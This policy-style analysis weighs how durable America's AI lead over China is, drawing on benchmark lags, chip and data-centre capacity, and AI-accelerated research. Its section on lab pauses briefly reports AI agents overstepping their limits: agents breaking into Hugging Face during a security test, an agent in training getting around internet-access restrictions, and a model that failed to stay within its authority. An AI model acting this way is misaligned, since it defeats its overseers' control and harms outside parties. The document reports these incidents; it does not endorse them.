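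The pattern was similar for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai described it as comparable on coding tests to American models no more than two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched an American model from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, it matched one from February 2026, a lag of four months.

The British institute estimates more broadly that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. That result, which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 465*, rests on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. Clark adds that the gap is a bit longer on extended simulated attacks. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months the institute measured through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months. Epoch uses its own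 cyber index, so the higher number doesn't show that the gap widened again over the summer.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones in general ability by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Its figures for open-weight models are lower: it put their average lag at three months in October 2025 and has measured an average of four since January 2026. Those two averages describe different groups of companies, so the increase doesn't show that China slipped by a month. The best open-weight models used to be American. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 129 on Epoch's index, against 125 for the best Chinese model at the time. The strongest open-weight models now come from China.

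The four-month average lag also comes with an average gap of eight points, which should take about seven months to gain at 14 points a year. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows a similar mismatch on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, as high as an American model released 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 had meanwhile reached 60. The lag in months measures how long ago American models were at the current Chinese level, while the gap in points measures how far ahead they are now. A big jump by the leader immediately widens the gap in points but not the lag in months.

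### One release is not a trend

Kimi K3 shows how much a model's ranking depends on the date. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models.

A rank also depends on which models the evaluator counts. In Epoch's table, seven models released before K3 have higher scores, which would make K3 eighth on its first day. Five of the seven are versions of OpenAI's models, so K3 would rank higher if the evaluator counted only each company's best model. Ranks also don't measure how far apart models are, so the models in third and ninth place could be almost equally good.

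A country's lag grows by one month every month until one of its companies releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly. China can therefore seem to be catching up just after a Chinese release and falling behind just after an American one, even if its lag is steady over the long run.

Even at its best, K3 was uneven. When the British and American testers asked it to attack a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. On 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Axios's headline would have been accurate for building web pages, where K3 beat Fable 5 and Sol in Arena's ranking.

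### How scores go wrong

Once most models can solve nearly every problem on a test, their scores converge even if their abilities differ widely. In CAISI's results for one university mathematics competition, all four models scored between 93 and 96 per cent, including GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model. This effect may explain some of this year's fall in the percentage gap, but nobody can check unless Bloomberg publishes its list of tests.

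Developers also tune their models to well-known tests, either deliberately or by accident when the questions leak into the training data. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The private results could overstate the gap, because people often run open Chinese models on outside companies' servers, where they may perform worse. CAISI avoided that problem by hosting the models itself, and it still found a large gap on the private test PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Claude Opus 4.8, one of the two American models that Z.ai had compared it with.

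Chinese analysts can rerun a public test, but its results are the easiest to inflate. They have to take the results of a private American test on trust, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls on chips. Chinese institutes could solve this by writing their own private tests and running them on both countries' models.

Beijing would still have to decide how to run the tests. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Scores also depend on the software around a model and how much text the model is allowed to process. CAISI tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing faults in real software, and it thinks such differences in setup are the likely reason.

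A fair comparison needs the same set-up for both countries' models. If an analyst compared an American model's score from software its maker had tuned for it with a Chinese model's score from a plain set-up, he would overestimate the American lead, even if both scores were correct.

Safeguards can make the American lead look smaller. CAISI switched off the outer layer of safety filters on the American models for its capability tests, because filters make models refuse some tasks. The public versions keep those filters, so a Chinese tester with an ordinary account would probably underestimate American models' hacking ability. Tests of released models also miss whatever the laboratories have finished but not yet released.

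On balance, the known errors probably make the American lead look smaller than it is. Saturated tests, tuning, filters and unreleased models all lead to underestimates. Poorly hosted Chinese models and test set-ups that favour American models make the lead look larger, but a careful tester can correct for both.

### Does a lead of months last?

Analysts need a series of scores over time to judge whether a lead is durable, and Epoch's table contains one. The figures below compare the best American and best Chinese models available at each date. The lag is how long before that date an American model first outscored the Chinese one.

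| End of | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 144.6 | 139.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| June 2025 | 147.5 | 142.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| September 2025 | 150.0 | 145.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| December 2025 | 155.1 | 146.5 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| March 2026 | 158.6 | 149.4 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| June 2026 | 162.5 | 153.6 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| August 2026 | 162.5 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

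Each score has a margin of error of two or three points, so the small changes mean little. The jump in the gap from about five points to about nine is harder to dismiss because it lasted for three quarters in a row. A Chinese analyst looking at the figures in June could reasonably have decided that the American lead was growing. Tang Jie of Z.ai had said in January that the gap might be widening, and these figures support him. Then a single release, K3, brought the gap back to five points. The table ends in August, so it can't show whether the gap has widened since.

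A gap that widens for three quarters is still much better evidence of a durable lead than one record score. But it was not enough to prove one here, and a planner who had treated it as proof would have looked wrong within weeks.

The series also shows why a steady lag in months isn't always reassuring. Between December and June the lag fell by almost two months, but the gap in points hardly moved because each month of lag represented more progress. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, Epoch's frontier rose by 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag equaled 3.5 points. At the current pace it equals about eight. If AI progress sped up again, China could stay seven months behind while the gap in ability grew.

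If Chinese companies stayed six months behind, American companies would have each new ability to themselves for about half a year, and then they would have the next one. In the earlier inequality, D could be very long, because the United States would always be ahead. But the decline in China's position, p − p′, would stay small unless six months of AI progress made a real difference to who would win a war, and test scores can't show whether it would.

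Better evidence of a durable lead would be a lag that grew for a year or more, through several major Chinese releases, on tests that developers had not seen. A long lag alone would not be enough, because Chinese models were 14 months behind at one point before 2025 and had cut that to less than four by March 2025. But past recoveries are a useful guide only if the conditions behind them continue. Chinese developers needed chips, and American agencies accuse them of also training models on American models' answers. Washington is trying to restrict access to both.

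### Headlines and measurements

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, argues that American beliefs about the AI race go beyond what the measurements support. She was responding to a September 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

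Qian points out that Epoch's index has consistently shown China behind, but commentators keep announcing that it is catching up or winning. She thinks they reach this conclusion by also counting things such as China's engineers, electricity and data, or its success at putting AI to use. Many of these claims are weaker than they sound. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use the surplus for AI without advanced chips. And of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. In her view, people mistake ambitions for achievements and generalize from a few striking examples because they are afraid of losing.

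She is right that the United States has stayed ahead on general tests, but she overstates the lead when she describes China as "nowhere close to catching up," since the gap was about five points in August. She also dismisses electricity and talent because they would not help China overtake during a short American slowdown. But a leader deciding whether to fight has to think many years ahead, and electricity and talent could matter much more over that period.

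Chinese leaders also read American warnings that China has nearly caught up in AI, and these warnings could make them less afraid of a lasting American lead. They should discount the warnings somewhat, because the Americans who issue them often want stricter chip controls or fewer rules for their own companies.

Other headlines could frighten him. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported CAISI's findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro as a sign that Chinese models were losing ground, though CAISI described a lead of about eight months as typical. CAISI's report and the claim that China had erased the American lead came less than three months apart. On Epoch's index, the gap between the best models fell from about eleven points to five in that time, and the lag shortened by about one month.

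## What do chips, data centres and power supply reveal?

AI models run on specialised chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centres. The largest of these sites can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego, and they are hard to hide and take a long time to copy. A Chinese engineer who learns how an American model works may be able to apply the method within weeks, but he still needs the chips to train a model. Computing power should therefore be a better guide than test scores to how long an American lead will last.

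Large data centres take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from groundbreaking to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). So by tracking construction, an analyst in Beijing can already see part of the computing power that American companies will have in 2028.

### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how outsiders estimate a site's capacity. Epoch's researchers check commercial satellite images for three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They then search local permit databases. American companies normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the applications often include blueprints. China has its own reconnaissance satellites and can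 read the same permits, so its analysts should be able to do at least as well.

Cooling equipment is the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The researchers use each cooling unit's type, size and number of fans to estimate how much heat it can remove. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit gave almost exactly the same figure.

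Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) applies the method to a site in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Satellite images show workers clearing land in February 2025. By September the site had 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment. SpaceX's S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public, describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia processors using 210 megawatts. Epoch takes this figure to cover only the servers and adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, which gives 239 megawatts.

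The filing lists a second cluster of 220 megawatts and a further expansion of at least 400. These bring the servers' total to 830 megawatts, or 946 with the extra 14 per cent, and the site had apparently reached this level by June 2026. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts and the power supply about 900, so the three estimates are within about 11 per cent of each other. The site's 440,000 processors each do about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an Nvidia H100, an older chip that analysts use as a common unit. Colossus 2 therefore has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s.

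Bluffing on this scale would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the land, buildings and utilities for a one-gigawatt site cost $12 billion, excluding chips. A company that exaggerated its capacity would also have to lie to its investors.

Honest mistakes are more likely. When the researchers first analysed a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside. About 80 per cent of Epoch's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Its database covers only an estimated 46 per cent (30 to 79 per cent) of the world's AI computing power, so the big sites are much easier to measure than the national total.

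### What the building doesn't show

A half-built data centre is good evidence that its owner intends to have more computing power and will probably get it, but much weaker evidence of what the chips will do. Anthropic and Cursor, which makes programming software, use Colossus 2 alongside its owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, while Google and Meta use many of theirs to choose adverts and recommend content. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026), the companies that build the best models still use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

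The national total of chips is best read as a ceiling on what the United States could devote to frontier AI. Many of the chips do other work, such as running adverts, so a Chinese planner who assumed that all of them were training frontier models would overestimate the current effort. But their owners could reassign many of them if they or Washington decided that a training run mattered more.

Satellite images also can't show how well a company uses its chips, as Chinese officials should know from experience. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) measures a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia in the same way as the American ones, using blurred fans and water vapour as signs that a building is running. It then lowers its estimate of the number of chips, because only about 76 per cent of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied. The central government has repeatedly told local officials not to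 waste money on low-quality data centres, according to Trivium China (2026).

Beijing can learn little from data centre construction about whether American AI is hype, because companies build the same data centres whether they are right or wrong about AI. Whether the spending earns a return is a separate question. Construction is useful for judging whether a real lead would last.

### American and Chinese totals

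Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are the largest American spenders. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts their combined capital spending plans for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, as of the end of October. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) gives a slightly higher total. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $730 billion would pay for about 19 gigawatts of AI data centres, though some of the money goes to other things. Spending also takes time to produce capacity. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

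Chinese spending is less well documented. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* cites a Goldman Sachs projection of $70 billion in data-centre spending by Chinese internet companies, about a tenth of the American figure. Introl sells computing infrastructure, and the two totals may not cover the same things, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

Estimates of existing chips are better. The five largest American owners (the four above plus Oracle) held over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so Chinese companies had roughly one million, slightly less than Colossus 2 has today.

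China's official count gives a similar result. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports 788 exaflops for June 2025 and a forecast of 1,037 for the end of that year. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. At the precision used in the count, an H100 provides about a thousandth of an exaflop, so the forecast equals a little over a million H100s.

Both figures leave out some of the chips that Chinese companies can use. American rules ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China but allow Chinese companies to use them remotely (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented and smuggled chips and estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or about an eighth of the world total. Tao quotes an older estimate of 15 per cent for China and 70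 per cent for the United States. The American advantage could be from about fivefold to about fourteenfold, depending mostly on how one counts rented chips. The smaller Chinese figure is probably the relevant one for a leader thinking about war, because American companies could cut off rented chips in a crisis.

The gap between the biggest sites is wider. Colossus 2 was the largest in September 2026, at 946 megawatts. By November, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Huawei's Horinger site has 170 megawatts and 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power. Another site in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance possibly uses, has 221 megawatts and should reach 700 in late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). It would then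 have about a fifth of the computing power that Colossus 2 is planned to have earlier that year.

### Chinese chips

China could close the gap by making its own chips, and Huawei is its leading chip designer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Allowing for differences in chip performance, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the top of the estimated range.

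The immediate problem is memory. An AI chip needs a constant supply of data, which usually comes from stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use Chinese HBM. Half of the total will use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024. That stockpile will probably run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

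Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans to ship systems this year that link up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Such a large system works well only if its software keeps distant chips from waiting for one another, and Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but couldn't finish the run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek is now preparing a large order of Huawei chips for a planned data centre of about one gigawatt, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, so it may think the software has improved. The software should also improve as more Chinese developers use it.

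A Huawei executive has claimed that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American restrictions, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports. He has reason to exaggerate, because his company sells chips and he needs to please the government. Beijing can check such claims against factory records that foreign analysts don't see, though officials may have filtered those records too.

Epoch's researchers expect Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. If they are right, the American advantage in computing power will last four years or more. In the first section's main example, four years of weakness was slightly too short to make war look better than waiting. A planner justifying a strike on these grounds would have to forecast chip production well into the 2030s, which nobody can do with much confidence.

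### Electricity

China's clearest advantage is its surplus of electricity, while American companies are having to find their own power supply. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that North America accounts for 80 per cent of the power in 2025 proposals for giant data centres, and that the largest of these data centres would have their own off-grid power plants. In Inner Mongolia, wind turbines already stand near the data centres, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*.

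A country with cheap power to spare can partly make up for poor chips by using more electricity. The Chinese site at Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.85 at Colossus 2, so it uses about two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing power.

But all the chips Huawei makes this year would need less than two gigawatts at Horinger's rate, while Nvidia's output would need almost 20 at Colossus 2's, though not all of it in the United States. Electricity could therefore slow the Americans well before it limits China.

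### How better methods erode a lead

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer calculations. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power can match today's best result once the computing power needed for it has fallen tenfold. The delay in months is

12 × log(deficit) ÷ log(yearly fall)

If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a tenfold deficit in computing power delays the follower by about 25 months. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, the delay is about 15 months. The follower can also shorten the delay by adding chips. If China doubled its computing power every year while the requirement fell threefold, the combined effect would be sixfold a year, and the delay would again be about 15 months.

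The delays grow with the logarithm of the deficit, so a hundredfold deficit would only double them, to about 50 and 31 months. Huge ratios between American and Chinese chip output can therefore exaggerate how long China would take to match a particular American result.

Better methods alone won't let the follower draw level, because American companies use them too. Suppose the leader keeps ten times as much computing power as the follower, and methods keep improving at the same pace. The follower will match the leader's current result in 25 months, but by then the leader will have used the same new methods and its greater computing power to train something better. The follower will need another 25 months to match that, so the lag will stay the same.

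Matching an old result can still be very useful. If Beijing fears an American model that finds flaws in Chinese software, a Chinese model with the same ability could find many of those flaws first, even if the Americans had built better models by then.

The actual lag is much shorter than the formula predicts. The best Chinese model was about six months behind in August 2026. With requirements falling sixfold a year, that lag implies a deficit of only about 2.4 times. One likely reason is that American companies spread their chips over many uses, so the gap between the two countries' largest training runs is smaller than the gap between their total stocks of chips. Chinese developers also copy published methods and allegedly train on American models' answers. A planner who estimated the lag from the national ratio of chips would place China one or two years further behind than it is.

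But even a lag of zero would not make the two countries equal, because running a model also takes chips. If both had the same model and the United States had ten times as many chips to run it on, it could have ten copies writing code or searching for software flaws for every Chinese copy. More efficient methods would let each copy run on fewer chips in both countries, but would not change the ratio. In the earlier inequality, a computing advantage affects the size of the power shift, p − p′, as well as how long it lasts.

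Running models already takes a great deal of computing capacity in China. According to official figures cited by The Next Web, the country's models handled about 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in early 2024 and 140 trillion a day in March 2026. Chips used for this work are not available for training.

### What could shrink the advantage

Shortages could slow the American build-out. The owners of Colossus 2 installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Memory is scarce for everyone, and Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip because of cost and limited supply. The shortage hurts China more, because Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei.

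Local opposition can block data centres because local authorities issue many of the permits. A refusal in one county is more likely to move a site than to reduce the national total, unless many counties refuse at once. Beijing would see any slowdown in the same images and filings that show the growth.

Chinese progress is a slower threat to the lead. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario where China vastly expands its memory production. That would be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, because by then China might have its own machines for printing the most advanced chips and American companies might be short of power. Few of the estimates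 above extend far enough to test this.

Smuggling is unlikely to change the balance. By one estimate, over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China illegally in 2024, or about half a per cent of the world's current computing power.

A decision in Washington could change it much faster. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so the sale would roughly quadruple the computing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The export controls are thus a large part of why the American lead looks durable, and a president can relax them.

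Exporting chips could also ease the commitment problem slightly, since Washington would be handing over part of the source of its strength. Washington could stop selling at any time, but it couldn't easily take back chips already running in Inner Mongolia. Beijing would therefore have more reason to trust delivered chips than a promise, but it would still have to decide how far to rely on a supplier that had cut it off before.

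## What could Beijing learn from inside the American laboratories?

Satellites can show Beijing how much computing power American companies have, but not what their researchers do with it. Those researchers might be using AI to build better AI. If that speeds up their work enough, an American lead of a few months could keep growing, and people outside the companies might not notice for some time. Patell and Guest mention this compounding as one way a small lead could become much larger.

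### How AI could speed up its own development

A company that uses its best model to write code and run experiments should get its next model sooner. That model can do more of the work, so the one after it should arrive sooner still. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI), and the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* discusses it.

Improvements also tend to get harder to find, because researchers make the easy ones first. Each model therefore takes less time to develop than the last only if AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. Suppose a company's first improvement takes a year, and each improvement makes research 50 per cent faster but the next improvement 20 per cent harder. The second then takes 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8 years and the third 0.64. If each improvement instead made the next one 60 per cent harder, the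 second would take 1.07 years and the third 1.14, so progress would slow despite AI's help.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also accounts for the time a company needs to train, test and deploy a better model before its researchers can benefit from it. A long delay slows the loop even when the condition for acceleration holds.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 per cent. One might measure the effect of better AI on the speed of research, and another the effect of faster research on AI. In a simple model with one loop, the acceleration sustains itself if the product of the two elasticities, e, is above 1. If e is below 1, and chips and staff keep growing steadily, the pace of progress settles at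 1/(1 − e) times what it would be without AI's help. If e is 0.5, for example, it settles at double. From a rough calculation in September 2026, Cunningham and his co-authors found that the feedback was too weak to sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger.

Such a loop matters for China even if Chinese companies have one too. In the first example, a Chinese company that followed the same path six months later would stay six months behind, but its lag measured in improvements would grow from half an improvement when the American company finished its first to about 1.2 when it finished its fifth. The lag in time would also grow if the Chinese loop were weaker, perhaps because China had fewer chips to run its AI researchers on. If each improvement made Chinese research only 10 per cent faster, the lag would grow from six months at the first improvement to more than two years at the fourth,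 although copying American results would shorten it.

### What the companies publish

Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that public tests show what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up building the next one, so the company published some internal figures. The code each engineer contributed per day had risen eightfold, though Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. People still had to review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that their reviews had become the bottleneck.

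In September, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure was for August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration* (2026), came out the same month. It claimed that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every human workday. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, this figure measures how much work the company gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

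The companies choose what to count in all these figures, and outsiders can't check the results. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. A Chinese analyst could reasonably take the rise from 1 to 26 per cent as a sign that Claude is doing more of the research, but couldn't work out from it how much faster the research was going.

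### Is Anthropic moving twice as fast?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the pace of AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is a plausible cause.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In September the company still reported no sustained doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that on 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it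 told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company is heading.

Anyone in Beijing who relied on the public documents would therefore have learned of the doubling about three months after Anthropic privately thought it plausible. The company's August statement also understated the pace, where a suspicious reader would have expected it to exaggerate.

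METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If so, Chinese analysts could have missed the change even if they had measured every data centre correctly from above.

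METR's estimate is better evidence than the companies' own figures, but it covers tasks that are easy to specify and check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR also gave little weight to informal staff polls, in which users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive.

A doubling of the pace is also compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself. METR estimates from test scores that the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9. If AI supplied 80 per cent of that rise, it accounts for about 38 per cent of current progress. In the simple model, that share equals e, so e would be about 0.4. If the pace had tripled, e would still be only about 0.53. These numbers are rough because they assume that AI contributed nothing to the earlier pace and that the loop has had its full effect. If the loop hasn't yet had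 its full effect, e is higher.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, is more worried. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. One doubling can't show whether the acceleration will compound, but a second doubling a year later, without a faster build-out of chips, would be much stronger evidence that it was.

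Even a self-sustaining loop might matter less for war than it seems. Cunningham and his co-authors allow that AI might get better at narrow AI research tasks without improving as much at other valuable work. American laboratories could then pull far ahead on their own measures while p − p′, the decline in China's chances in a war, hardly changed.

### Models the public never sees

METR's estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. From the released models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this reading was valid but thinks the internal models rule it out.

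Unreleased models also distort estimates of the lag in months. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and its head, Amodei, later wrote that the delay had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Suppose American companies typically hold a finished model for four months before releasing it, and Chinese companies for one. A six-month lag between releases would then mean a nine-month lag between finished models. Beijing can ask Chinese companies what finished models they are holding back, but it has to guess for American companies.

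A company may also hold a model back because the model isn't ready. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests. So an unreleased model can be more capable than anything on sale and still be a poor tool for an army or a company.

Laboratories sometimes publish the work of a model they have not released. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one such model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Chinese mathematicians can verify those proofs without trusting OpenAI, so the proofs are much better evidence of the model's ability than a claimed test score. But they don't show whether the model can improve other models or plan a military campaign.

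Other models go only to approved customers. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber this way after it found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Firefox's code is public, so Chinese experts may be able to study the repairs, even though they can't run the model.

### What does a pause mean?

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. It announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next base model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable.

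An official in Beijing could read these pauses as proof that American models have become dangerously capable. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for a slowdown the same weekend that the company described its accelerating research. The official could also read the pauses as a sign of weakness, since a company that can't control its agents may not be able to use them safely for anything important, or could dismiss them as done for show.

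Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* presents the case that Anthropic's training delay was staged. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see the day training starts. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, while its products kept arriving on time. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the article accepts that the schedule really did change. Satellites couldn't confirm the delay, because Anthropic could keep the same chips busy serving customers.

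All three explanations predict an announcement like Amodei's, so the announcement does little to show which one is right. The break-in is better evidence that the agents were dangerous, because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI took responsibility. It is also evidence that the agents were poorly controlled, but it can't show how long China would need to build agents with the same skills.

A real six-week delay would shorten a six-month lead by up to a quarter if Chinese companies kept working. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. But one purpose of its delay was to protect its models' trained parameters, or weights, from theft. If better security works, future American leads will last longer, so Beijing could see the pause as helpful this year but harmful later.

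### Staff, stolen files and distillation

China can also learn from researchers who move from American laboratories to Chinese companies. A researcher like Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and now works at Tencent, may know which approaches failed as well as which succeeded. This knowledge is valuable, but it starts to go out of date once the researcher leaves.

Stolen files can also be out of date. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files between May 2022 and spring 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding started a company in China and told potential backers that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's system.

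A jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October Washington sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with the case (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

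The files in the Ding case might have helped a Chinese company build a data centre, but Beijing could not have learned from them whether AI would be speeding up American research three years later. The court found no adequate proof that Ding was working for Beijing, so officials there may never have seen the files. Prosecuted cases are a poor sample of espionage because they leave out everyone who wasn't caught.

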